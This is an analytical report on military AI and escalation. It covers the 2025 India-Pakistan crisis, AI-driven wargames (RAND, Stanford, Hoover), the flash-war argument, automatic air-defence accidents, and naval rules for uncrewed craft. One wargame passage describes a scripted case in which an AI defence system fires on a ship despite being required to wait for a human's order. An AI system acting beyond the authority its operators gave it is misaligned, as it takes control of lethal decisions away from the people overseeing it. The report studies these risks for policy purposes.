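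*The New York Times* reported that the strike on Nur Khan alarmed American officials and helped bring them into the crisis, but Clary points out that Vance telephoned Modi to warn of a probable "dramatic escalation" at 9.30 p.m. on 9 May, hours before the strike. Clary suggests that Washington may have seen Pakistan preparing missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces, but no public evidence shows that it did. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported intelligence that India had fired a BrahMos cruise missile. India seems to have used that type on 7 May too, so a launch alone would hardly have been new.

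The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, on the morning of 10 May and offered American help in starting talks. He also spoke to India's foreign minister. Pakistan's head of military operations called his Indian counterpart on their hotline at 9.15, but the Indian general did not answer, officially because he was in a meeting. The two generals spoke at 1.15 and agreed the ceasefire at 3.30. President Trump announced it about half an hour before India did. He said that the United States had mediated it, but India says that the two militaries settled the matter between themselves.

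Both accounts are partly right. India had said since 7 May that it would stop if Pakistan did, so the United States did not invent the terms, and the two generals made the agreement. But Rubio seems to have persuaded Pakistan's leaders to seek a ceasefire that morning, and he gave them a reason they could present at home. Iran offered to help and China offered to play a constructive role, according to CSIS's *What Led to the Recent Crisis Between India and Pakistan?*, but Clary found no sign that any other mediator was as effective as the United States.

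Fear of nuclear war probably influenced the conflict mainly through its effect on Washington. The command authority announcement may have prompted Rubio's call to Munir, though it is unknown which came first. India had plans to go further. Its army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, said in January 2026 that the armed forces had received "certain directions" on 10 May about what to do if the conflict escalated, according to Greater Kashmir.

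### What happened to the nuclear shield

India's responses to terrorist attacks are a test of Kapur's claim that nuclear weapons shield Pakistan. India mobilised a large army in 2001, sent raiders across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed one place in undisputed Pakistan in 2019 and struck a much wider range of targets in 2025 (South Asian Voices, 2025).

Any protection that nuclear weapons gave Pakistan from Indian retaliation weakened with each crisis. But in 2025 India was careful not to mobilise its army for an attack across the international border, which McClafferty says would have crossed one of Pakistan's nuclear red lines. Nuclear weapons therefore still seem to have protected Pakistan from a ground attack, as Kapur would expect, while the air war looked more like the smaller wars that Snyder predicted. Missiles and drones let India punish Pakistan without the ground invasion that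 Pakistan's nuclear threats are best suited to prevent.

McClafferty concludes that the crisis fits the stability-instability model, because neither side had much reason to use nuclear weapons first and both thought they could control escalation. Many Pakistani experts reject that description. They say that Pakistan's nuclear posture is meant to leave India no room for conventional attacks, and that Pakistan's response in May achieved this. Modi, by contrast, said after the ceasefire that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would strike again after another terrorist attack.

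Both governments therefore believe that they won and that they were in control. White doubts that they were in control, and thinks much of the fighting was "improvisational and opportunistic". Clary gives them more credit, and writes that both sides calibrated their attacks even when the other side misread them. One of McClafferty's interviewees worried that the next confrontation would start where this one stopped.

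### Along the Line of Control since the ceasefire

Drones kept crossing the border after the ceasefire. Kashmir Life's *9 Drone Intrusions Reported Along Jammu Kashmir International Border in 2025-26* reports that India's defence ministry counted 863 intrusions in 2025–26, at least nine of them on the international border in Jammu and Kashmir. Many of the others were probably smuggling flights, since smugglers use drones to bring drugs and weapons into Punjab.

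In January 2026 Indian forces spotted a handful of small drones each day for several days. The drones flew low with their lights on, according to The Pioneer's *Rein in drones, India warns Pakistan*. Dwivedi, India's army chief, believed they were "defensive drones" looking for signs of an Indian attack. India complained through the military hotline and told Pakistan to control them (Khaleej Times' *India has told Pakistan to control 'drone intrusions', Indian army chief says* (2026)). This mild response to flights over one of the world's most heavily guarded borders supports the idea that reconnaissance drones have become routine there.

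An American adviser quoted by Ali (2025) thought that rounds of drone and missile attacks could become as familiar as artillery fire along the Line of Control. As of early December 2026, that had not happened between the Indian and Pakistani armies.

Indian officials became more worried later in the year. Security forces searched part of Poonch district on 29 August after somebody saw a suspected Pakistani drone (Kashmir Life, *Searches Begin After Suspected Drone Sighting Near LoC*). In September unnamed officials said that the drones were watching Indian troops to help militants cross the Line of Control, and that some militants had been waiting for more than a year (Nanjappa 2026, *Pakistan ramps up drone activity along LoC amid growing pressure to infiltrate*). Nobody outside the Indian government has confirmed these claims.

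Both countries have been arming for another round of fighting. Dwivedi set a target of 5,000 drones for each army command and a strike range of 100 km (Singh, 2026, *Army Chief Outlines India's Mega Drone Push*). Across India's six operational commands, that would mean about 30,000 drones. The Indian army is also preparing a missile and rocket force (India TV, 2026, *Indian Army warns Pakistan over recent drone activities in Jammu and Kashmir*), and Pakistan announced its own rocket force in August 2025. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Turkey, which already supplied Pakistan with drones, wanted to set up a plant there to assemble more. If drones do give governments a less escalatory option than missiles, that option will be less useful to governments that can launch missiles just as quickly.

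Militants inside Pakistan have carried out the deadliest drone attacks since the ceasefire. Infobae's *Pakistán denunció un ataque con drones que mató a dos soldados* (2026) reports that about 60 attacks in two western provinces killed 36 people in the first half of 2026, up from 13 attacks and 13 deaths in the same months of 2025. On 14 November, armed quadcopters killed two soldiers on patrol in Balochistan. Pakistan's military said India had financed and equipped the attackers, according to Arab News' *Pakistan military says 24 militants, four soldiers killed in western provinces* (2026). India has repeatedly denied such accusations.

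Pakistan did not strike India in response. But the crises of 2019 and 2025 both began when militants killed Indians and India held Pakistan responsible, and Pakistan now makes the same accusation against India. A quadcopter assembled from commercial parts would leave investigators even less evidence than the gunmen at Pahalgam did. White observes that India's partners no longer expect it to prove Pakistan's guilt before it retaliates, which leaves less time to find out who sent the drone.

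## A wargame in which machines made the decisions

Software may have picked some of the radars that India attacked in May 2025, but people planned the raids. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND in 2020 and written by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, describes a wargame in which machines made far more of the decisions.

The game was set in a future in which China was the strongest power in East Asia. The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the team wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions. They had thought robots might simply destroy one another without anyone caring much.

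### From a blockade to a missile attack

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves in December 2020. China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, a central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. The attack achieved little because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on Laoshi. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their warships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China watched without acting.

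China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. It sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

Nobody had died up to this point. Japan and the United States then decided they had tolerated enough and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. "It was a different game after that," Wong said. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets around the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory. The game stopped there, but the American side said it would next have considered attacking China's carriers.

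The sequence agrees with Lin-Greenberg's experiments in one respect, since the first deaths provoked a much stronger reaction than the lost machines had. It also shows how restraint over lost machines may end. China sank an uncrewed ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft, and may have thought these attacks were safe because they killed no one, but the losses added up until the allies killed a crew.

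### The automatic setting as a signal

A government that switches its ships' defences to automatic is trying to commit itself in advance, so that an attacker cannot hope a captain will hesitate to fire at an incoming missile. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), an article for Vox, describes a more alarming hypothetical from the political scientist Michael Horowitz. In it, President Kennedy programs the American fleet during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to run the blockade. This resembles a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window.

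Handing decisions to machines works as a commitment only if the rival can see that it has happened. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that autonomous and remotely controlled weapons can look identical from outside. The difference may be a checkbox on a screen, which the owner can untick within minutes. A state can therefore easily bluff about having given up human control, or quietly take it back.

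China's indifference to the automatic ships in the RAND game is unsurprising, because missile defences threaten only a side that has already fired a missile.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) considers robots that guard South Korea and strike North Korean targets once enough troops cross the border. To convince Seoul that Washington would not call the robots off, their designers would have to make them stop accepting orders from American commanders at the moment of attack. A software fault or a large military exercise could then start a war.

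RAND's players did not seem to see uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment to an ally. The researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter better, but that replacing them would not necessarily look like a reduced commitment. Leys, following Schelling's reasoning about tripwires, expected South Korea to react badly if robots replaced American soldiers on its border. A single game is only weak evidence against that view.

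### Who decides and who is present

RAND used the game to compare what happens when humans or machines make the decisions and when humans or machines are present. Of the four combinations in the table below, it judged the top left the least escalatory and the bottom right the most. The other two entries apply the same reasoning.

| | People make most decisions | Machines make most decisions |
|---|---|---|
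| **Mostly machines present** | Escalation least likely and mistakes cheapest, because people can stop and think and an attack kills few of them (the United States and Japan) | More unexpected moves, but few deaths to avenge |
| **Mostly people present** | Fewer unexpected moves, but each mistake can kill | Escalation most likely and mistakes costliest, because nobody intervenes in time and each loss creates pressure to retaliate (China) |

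Many navies are close to the bottom right cell without having chosen to be. Crewed warships with automatic defences are common, while uncrewed warships that wait for a person's order are still rare. In the game, China's older fleet still needed sailors, which exposed its crews to machine decisions. A country that buys decision software faster than it replaces its crewed ships would end up in the same position.

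The game is better evidence for the effect of human presence than for the effect of machine decisions. The submarine's crew clearly mattered, but the allies, who had kept people in charge, ordered the attack on it. China's AI made the strangest move, a one-ship blockade, which failed and hurt nobody. RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, yet a blockade is slow, and the allies had time to puzzle over it. They misunderstood the move because they could not guess the reasoning behind it.

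Japan and the United States cautiously left decisions to people and sent machines forward, which let China choose when to escalate. They spent most of the game reacting. RAND thought the two countries should consider this drawback before insisting on human approval for every attack.

It is hard to say how much of that passivity came from human control. China began the game by announcing that it would impose its will on the region, while its opponents were defending the status quo. An aggressive side would probably have held the initiative with human admirals too. The finding about escalation is weaker for the same reason, since the side that relied on machines was also the one trying to change the status quo.

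RAND called the work exploratory. It was one game with a small group of players, and neither the United States nor China had yet deployed autonomous weapons in large numbers. The machines' behaviour therefore reflected what people in 2020 imagined such machines would do. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a game played once or twice is valuable for how and why its players reach their decisions as well as for what they decide. By that standard, the blockade is the most useful result, because the players on one side looked for the human intention behind a machine's decision and found none that made sense.

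### Later games

Several later games tested how well autonomous machines fight rather than whether a crisis escalates. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a commercial board game adapted to pit fully autonomous combat vehicles against ordinary forces. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) reports a game in which uncrewed submarines were useful but not decisive in a war over Taiwan.

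A game designed at Stanford came closer to RAND's question and had far more players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, each advising the American president. In the scenario, a US carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

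In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Each team was randomly told that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or poorly trained. The second move began after the president had used the weapon, regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and killed Chinese militiamen. Each team was then told that China wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were, and planned a response.

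China's attitude changed the response, but neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training measurably changed the advice. With about 24 teams per side in each comparison, the game could have missed a moderate effect, and most players saw the crisis from an American perspective. Still, it is odd that experts would write much the same rules for an accurate weapon as for an inaccurate one. If real officials behave similarly, a better weapon would not by itself lead them to use it more wisely.

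Keating played the Chinese side in a related game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. The commander of a Chinese naval force near Taiwan asked permission to switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of all the ships in the region. The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group allowed it on condition that a person gave the final order to fire. Days later it malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing some people aboard, and the United States moved towards a formal alliance with Taiwan.

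All the groups in that session insisted on human approval, however dangerous the crisis became. The malfunction was scripted, so it is not evidence that human approval fails. But a promise of human control would not prevent such a malfunction, since a weapon can exceed the authority its owners gave it. The other side would then have to decide whether to believe that it was an accident.

### The flash-war argument

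People in the games still had time between moves, but in the flash war that Altmann and Sauer describe, they would not. Their argument starts from the speed of autonomous weapons. A remotely controlled weapon has to wait for a signal to reach its operator and for the operator to think, so an autonomous weapon should usually shoot first in a direct fight. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, but conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor did.

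Suppose two rivals have both delegated such decisions and a crisis brings their drone swarms close together. Each swarm could destroy the other if it fired first, so the software on both sides must react to the first sign of an attack within a fraction of a second. It might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or an aircraft's unexpected swerve for an attack. One swarm would then fire and the other would fire back before people knew what had happened. The two sides cannot test how their swarms would interact, because neither will show the other its software.

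Two automatic systems can run away even when each follows a sensible rule, as an episode on Amazon in 2011 demonstrated. Two booksellers were using software to price the same out-of-print biology textbook. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the rules from the daily changes. One seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, presumably because it did not own the book and would have had to buy it from the first. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

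0.9983 × 1.27 ≈ 1.27

After ten rounds the book cost about 11 times its starting price, and after twenty about 120 times. The price reached $23.7 million before one of the sellers noticed. Anyone who examined either rule alone would have found no error in it.

The name "flash war" refers to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by nearly 9% within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another, and recovered within an hour. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading in such cases, but Altmann and Sauer stress that no authority could halt two states' weapons in the same way. During the Cold War, people prevented escalation when American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks. Officers had time to check the reports because even a missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

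Escalation could also happen without a mistake. Swarms are cheap, put no soldiers at risk and are hard to stop, so the side that attacks first would gain a great deal. Each government would know that the other had the same incentive. NTI's *Risky Business*, a summary of a seminar by Horowitz, reports his point that fighting at machine speed may let a country win faster but may also make it lose faster. A government that fears losing within hours therefore has another reason to act before it is sure that it must.

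Stopping such a war could be as hard as preventing it. In one of Leys's scenarios, American autonomous submarines have orders to sink Chinese warships, and the fighting then destroys the satellites that link them to their commanders. Two weeks later a ceasefire begins. A submarine that has not received word of it sinks a Chinese cruiser, and China leaves the talks.

### Replies

Critics can accept that automatic weapons may start shooting by accident and still doubt that a war would follow. Weapons take time to travel, however fast the software is. A subsonic anti-ship missile flying at 1,000 km/h needs six minutes to cover 100 km, and a drone needs much longer. Two swarms that meet over the sea can destroy each other in seconds, but any further attack needs weapons from somewhere else. That gives people time to intervene, unless they have automated the further attacks too.

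This reply is weaker for cyberattacks, which have no such delay. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has warned that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for anyone to intervene, according to the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (September 2026). An automatic response to a suspected intrusion might reach the computers that control a rival's missiles before an official on either side had read the first alert.

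Leaders would still decide how to respond to a clash, and losing a machine gives them less reason to go to war. Leys compares the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. In another of his scenarios, an American autonomous aircraft rams a Chinese drone that has come too close to a crewed fighter. He expects both governments to respond by sending more uncrewed patrols and concludes, as Lin-Greenberg later did, that such clashes would become more frequent but less dangerous.

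He also thinks that a malfunction can give a government that does not want to fight a reason not to, because it can accept that the other side's weapon went wrong even if it has doubts. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," he writes. Russia blamed a technical fault for a missile that one of its fighters released near a crewed British aircraft in 2022, and Britain accepted the explanation. But if a government could use the same excuse whenever an autonomous weapon fired, it could also fire one on purpose and blame a malfunction.

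AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine, but that arms races, miscalculation and machine speed can make people more likely to choose war. On this view, the question is how good leaders' information will be when they decide, rather than whether they will have a choice. After a ten-second battle that destroyed both sides' drones, a president would have incomplete recordings, a military that felt attacked, and a rival that also claimed to have been attacked. The president would also know that the first side to strike again might gain an advantage.

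More hopeful writers expect AI to improve that information. War on the Rocks' *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) accepts that AI could give commanders a much clearer picture and so more time to decide, but argues overall that military AI will speed up war and leave less time for decisions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests using advanced AI to explore where escalation tends to get out of control and where leaders can contain it. These benefits come from software that informs people. Better information might persuade someone to pull a swarm back early, but it does little once two swarms are within range of each other.

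Altmann and Sauer also limited their claim, expecting swarms to cause escalation only when both sides had them. As of 2026, Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* holds that there is too little evidence to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability. He thinks awareness of the dangers might even make governments more careful about where they use AI.

### When automatic defences fired by mistake

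Automatic air defences have existed for decades, and their accidents are the closest thing to a test. Some killed no one. In 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx gun set to pick out targets automatically. The gun fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and hit the *Missouri*. In 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected and survived.

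The American Patriot missile batteries did worse in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March one of them shot down the British Tornado mentioned earlier. A day or so later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot thought an enemy battery was about to fire and destroyed the radar with a missile. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. By the usual account, the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The crew readied the launchers without realising that the system would fire immediately in automatic mode.

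People supervised the Patriots throughout, but an official review quoted by Leys found that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". The crew that shot down the Tornado approved firing at a missile that did not exist, and the crew on 2 April never meant to fire. Supervisors who stop trusting the software can switch it off, but doing so during a real missile attack may be fatal.

The number of friendly aircraft made the errors likely. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the main phase of the war against nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. If the software had misidentified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. In a grey-zone rivalry the proportion would be far higher. Chinese aircraft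 have flown thousands of sorties near Taiwan without attacking it, so if a ship's software reported an attack there on an ordinary day, the report would almost certainly be wrong, yet it would look the same as a report of a real attack.

The F-16's shot at the Patriot radar is the closest of these cases to a flash war. An automated system set off the aircraft's warning receiver, and the pilot fired within seconds. The incident ended after one shot because both crews belonged to the same armed forces and could find out by radio what had happened. Two rivals would have no shared commander to tell them to stop, and each would suspect the other of lying.

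Mistakes between enemies have not automatically led to war either. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, during a skirmish with Iranian boats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Iran called the attack deliberate but did not widen the fighting with the United States, and later that month it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

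The most relevant accident involved two nuclear powers, although it was not an automatic engagement. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew more than 100 km past the border and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, killing nobody. India admitted the launch two days later, at first blamed a technical malfunction, and later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan's military tracked the missile in flight. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation, but did not fire back.

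Critics of the flash-war argument can fairly cite this case, since an unintended launch between hostile nuclear states ended without retaliation. But Pakistan's restraint depended on people who watched a missile cross their country for several minutes and decided to wait. Software set to launch a missile in response to any incoming one would have fired before the BrahMos landed, and the Pakistani missile would probably have carried a warhead.

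## Rules for encounters with craft that carry no crew

On 15 December 2016 the USNS *Bowditch*, an American survey ship, was about to pick up two underwater gliders some 50 nautical miles (93 km) north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. These small drones measure the sea's temperature and salinity. A Chinese navy submarine rescue ship lowered a boat and took one of them, according to Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. The Chinese crew acknowledged the Americans' radio calls but did not respond to their request to return the drone (The Christian Science Monitor's *Relations already tense, China warship seizes US Navy underwater drone*).

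Pentagon press secretary Peter Cook called the seizure unlawful (*Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook*, 2016). An American official told the Reuters reporter Stewart that the glider was a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning a state ship that no other state may seize, and that it carried a notice in English not to remove it from the water. China's defence ministry said that its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to protect passing ships. That was hard to believe, because the crew of the *Bowditch* was on the radio asking for it back.

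The ministry also complained about American surveys near China. Beijing has long held that a foreign navy needs a country's permission to survey within 200 nautical miles of its coast. But the nearest coast was the Philippines', so by that reasoning the Philippines, not China, had grounds to complain.

By Saturday, two days after the seizure, Washington had "secured an understanding" that China would return the drone, and the Chinese navy handed it over on Monday near where it had taken it, according to Lawfare's *Water Wars*. The United States had lost little, because it had about 130 similar vehicles and the data they gathered was unclassified.

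The seizure did not settle whether a glider is a vessel. Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, and a glider has neither. The seized glider might still count as another kind of government ship, and it was American property in any case. But several agreements on how navies should treat each other depend on definitions like this one.

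### Written for crews

Thomas Shugart's *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) looks for gaps in the main agreements. Shugart is a retired US submarine captain at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. The table combines his findings with the wording of the older texts.

| Rules | What they ask for | Where the drafters assumed a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Collision regulations, 1972 (all ships) | Giving way in a set order, showing standard lights, keeping a proper lookout at all times | The lookout must work "by sight and hearing", and the master has personal duties |
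| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 (United States and Soviet Union, now Russia) | No dangerous manoeuvres or simulated attacks, and regular meetings to review incidents | "Aircraft" means "manned" aircraft, and a ship must have a crew under naval discipline |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 (Pacific navies, voluntary) | Safe distances, standard radio phrases, no aiming of weapons or fire-control radar | Uncrewed vessels do not count as warships, and there is no agreed way to communicate with them |
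| US–China memorandum, 2014, and its supplement on aircraft, 2015 | No lights shone at a ship's bridge or lasers at people, and no boarding or salvage without consent | The definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships, and the advice on avoiding collisions is ambiguous for drones |

Some of these gaps are easy to fill. An uncrewed ship can carry cameras and microphones, and governments could agree that these count as a lookout. Other gaps concern the ways people interfere with drones. Under the 2014 memorandum, a commander should not point a laser at a sailor, but the memorandum does not cover blinding a drone's camera or jamming its control link.

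According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the memorandum takes its definition of a military vessel from Article 29 and a clause in the 2014 code, and that definition seems to exclude uncrewed craft. When China took the glider, the two countries had already agreed not to salvage each other's military vessels without consent, but because of this definition the agreement probably did not cover the glider.

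Shugart makes a similar point about the Reaper that a Russian fighter struck over the Black Sea in 2023. The Russians dumped fuel on the drone and flew across its path, which would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. In a longer report, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Shugart concedes that rules would probably not have stopped the Russians, who meant to harass the drone. But a rule would at least have given Washington a breach to raise at the regular meetings.

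Rules for crewed craft have a mixed record. The 1972 agreement made collisions between American and Soviet warships rarer and less severe, but Soviet ships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. Chinese warships have cut dangerously close to American destroyers since 2014. India and China had agreed to restrain their forces along their disputed border, yet their soldiers killed one another there in 2020. They mostly fought with fists and clubs because the agreements discouraged firearms, and that restraint during a deadly fight is perhaps the best argument for such rules.

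### The South China Sea exercise

In September 2023 CNAS tested new rules in a one-day workshop with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped pay for it, says the players included current and former American officials, military officers, diplomats, academics and AI company staff. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands and the United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed craft in the air and at sea. Groups of players worked through the crisis with different sets of rules already in force.

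The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their uncrewed craft even if China refused to do the same, or agreed and then broke the rules. Shugart gave Breaking Defense three reasons. The United States would probably program its craft to follow such rules anyway, so it would give up little by adopting them. A public declaration would put pressure on Beijing and let Washington frame later negotiations. Following the rules would also lower the risk of an accident even if China did not, just as careful driving does when other drivers are reckless.

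Suppose, for illustration, that an American craft does something dangerous in 2% of encounters and that a Chinese craft, independently, also does so in 2%. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%. If new rules cut the American figure to 0.5%, the total would fall to 1 − 0.995 × 0.98, or about 2.5%, but no American rule could bring it below China's 2%.

The calculation assumes that Chinese behaviour stays the same. If Chinese operators learn that American drones always give way, they may start flying closer to them. A state pressing a claim by small steps gains from forcing others out of the way, which ordinary drivers rarely do. If the Chinese figure rises to 4%, the total becomes 1 − 0.995 × 0.96, or about 4.5%, which is worse than with no rules. To address this, CNAS says Washington should reserve the right to suspend the rules at any time. That limits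 the damage but makes the promise less reassuring.

Most of the players also seem to have been American or allied, so the exercise is better evidence of what Washington would tolerate than of how Beijing would respond.

The exercises also suggested that the rules might be of little use in a full-blown crisis, when governments might want to harass and destroy each other's drones to apply pressure without killing anyone. Shugart calls this a stabilising "half-rung" on the escalation ladder.

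This creates a problem even outside crises. A government can more easily overlook a lost drone when nobody has died and the other side has broken no agreement. If new rules protect drones as the old ones protect crewed ships, destroying one becomes a violation, and CNAS itself warns that a state may treat a violation as grounds for escalating in return. Better rules could make accidents rarer but deliberate attacks harder to ignore. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many drone losses are accidents, and in the cases so far, most losses between rivals were deliberate.

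### An Autonomous Incidents Agreement

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a more ambitious plan in a paper for CNAS (2021), an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would follow the 1972 model. Governments would tell each other when they might send autonomous craft into disputed areas and would agree on how the craft should behave when they meet. Their armed forces would consult when a craft behaved strangely, possibly over a hotline during the incident. Lauren Kahn's *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023) argued that states should settle these rules early, while they could still influence the form of future military AI.

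The proposed incidents agreement would require less trust than a ban. Under an arms-control treaty, states agree not to develop, build or use some weapon, and each needs to know that the others are not cheating. Under an incidents agreement, they could keep every weapon they have, so a state that suspected cheating would be no more exposed than before.

Horowitz and Scharre want self-enforcing rules, where breaking a rule hurts the state that breaks it. They cite the existing legal ban on refusing to take prisoners, since an army that kills soldiers who surrender will face enemies who fight to the death. They suggest a state could declare that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back. If every navy did the same, no autonomous ship would start a fight.

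A promise to shoot second is hard to keep because naval combat rewards the side that fires first. Shugart emphasises this advantage, particularly for a missile-heavy navy such as China's. Submarines offer a discouraging precedent. Under the old law of maritime capture, a warship had to stop a merchant ship and see to its crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to sink, and by the First World War navies were torpedoing merchant ships without warning. The promise also depends on software correctly recognising that somebody else has shot first, and that judgement goes wrong in the flash-war scenarios.

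Horowitz expected less from the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and that a new version would work best in peacetime. He is also concerned that if two navies tell each other why their drones malfunctioned, each may end up with more reliable drones, and the United States may not want to help China improve its own.

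Off-limits areas are hard to agree on because several states claim the places where an accident would matter most, such as the waters around the Senkakus or the Spratlys, and a government that agrees to keep its craft away may seem to be weakening its claim. Under Shugart's milder proposal, either side could announce, during a crisis, an area where its uncrewed craft would carry no weapons.

### What governments have agreed since

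By early December 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had announced an extension of the 2014 memorandum to uncrewed craft. Their armed forces still meet to discuss it under a 1998 agreement on maritime safety talks. They met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed how each side had carried out the memorandum, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). They also agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The published Chinese summaries of the two meetings do not mention uncrewed craft, but they are so short that the omission proves little.

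These talks are the obvious place to start. CNAS recommends using them to negotiate small amendments, and *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, takes them as a model for separate talks on AI. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, also cited the 1972 agreement as a precedent for measures on military AI.

But Beijing objects to many of the American flights and voyages themselves, so safer conduct would not satisfy it. After the Hawaii meeting it repeated its opposition to "close-in reconnaissance", according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026). Because Beijing wants these patrols to stop, it has some reason to leave them slightly dangerous.

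Rules for civilian shipping have moved further. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for cargo ships steered from shore or by software. It took effect on 1 July. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) explains that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board. The agency expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. In 2024 CNAS reported that voluntary guidance was planned for 2025 and binding rules for 2028, so the binding rules have slipped by four years.

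The International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships does not apply to warships. It covers both remotely operated and autonomous ships, even those with some crew aboard, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. Naval negotiators could adopt the same broad scope, and the idea that one identifiable person is responsible for a ship with nobody aboard.

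### When nobody can see who is steering

Remotely flown and autonomous craft can look identical from outside, so CNAS lists whether a craft is remotely controlled or autonomous among the things a rival cannot readily verify, along with the conditions under which it will open fire. A rival can check a craft's position, movement, lights and broadcasts, and may be able to see some of its weapons.

Founders Pledge thought the workshop was right to treat all uncrewed craft alike. A remotely flown drone may switch to software control when it loses its link, so a rule that applied only to autonomous craft could start to apply halfway through a flight. Negotiators can avoid this problem by writing rules about conduct, such as requiring an uncrewed aircraft to keep a given distance from an airliner's route whether a person or software is flying it. Outside observers can see whether the aircraft complies.

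A rule setting an agreed radio frequency for warnings would have helped Japan's pilots, whose radio warnings and flares do not reach a drone's operator directly. A warning on that frequency could reach either the operator or software that could turn the drone away, and the pilot would not need to know which had responded.

Ordinary encounters reveal much less about when a craft will shoot than about how it manoeuvres. A ship programmed to hold its fire and one programmed to fire at any fast-approaching boat may both pass other vessels safely for years. CNAS proposes that neither side put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, but it also lists the presence of nuclear weapons among the things that a rival cannot easily verify. American policy is not to discuss which ships or aircraft carry them, so Washington might find it awkward even to declare that its uncrewed craft carry none.

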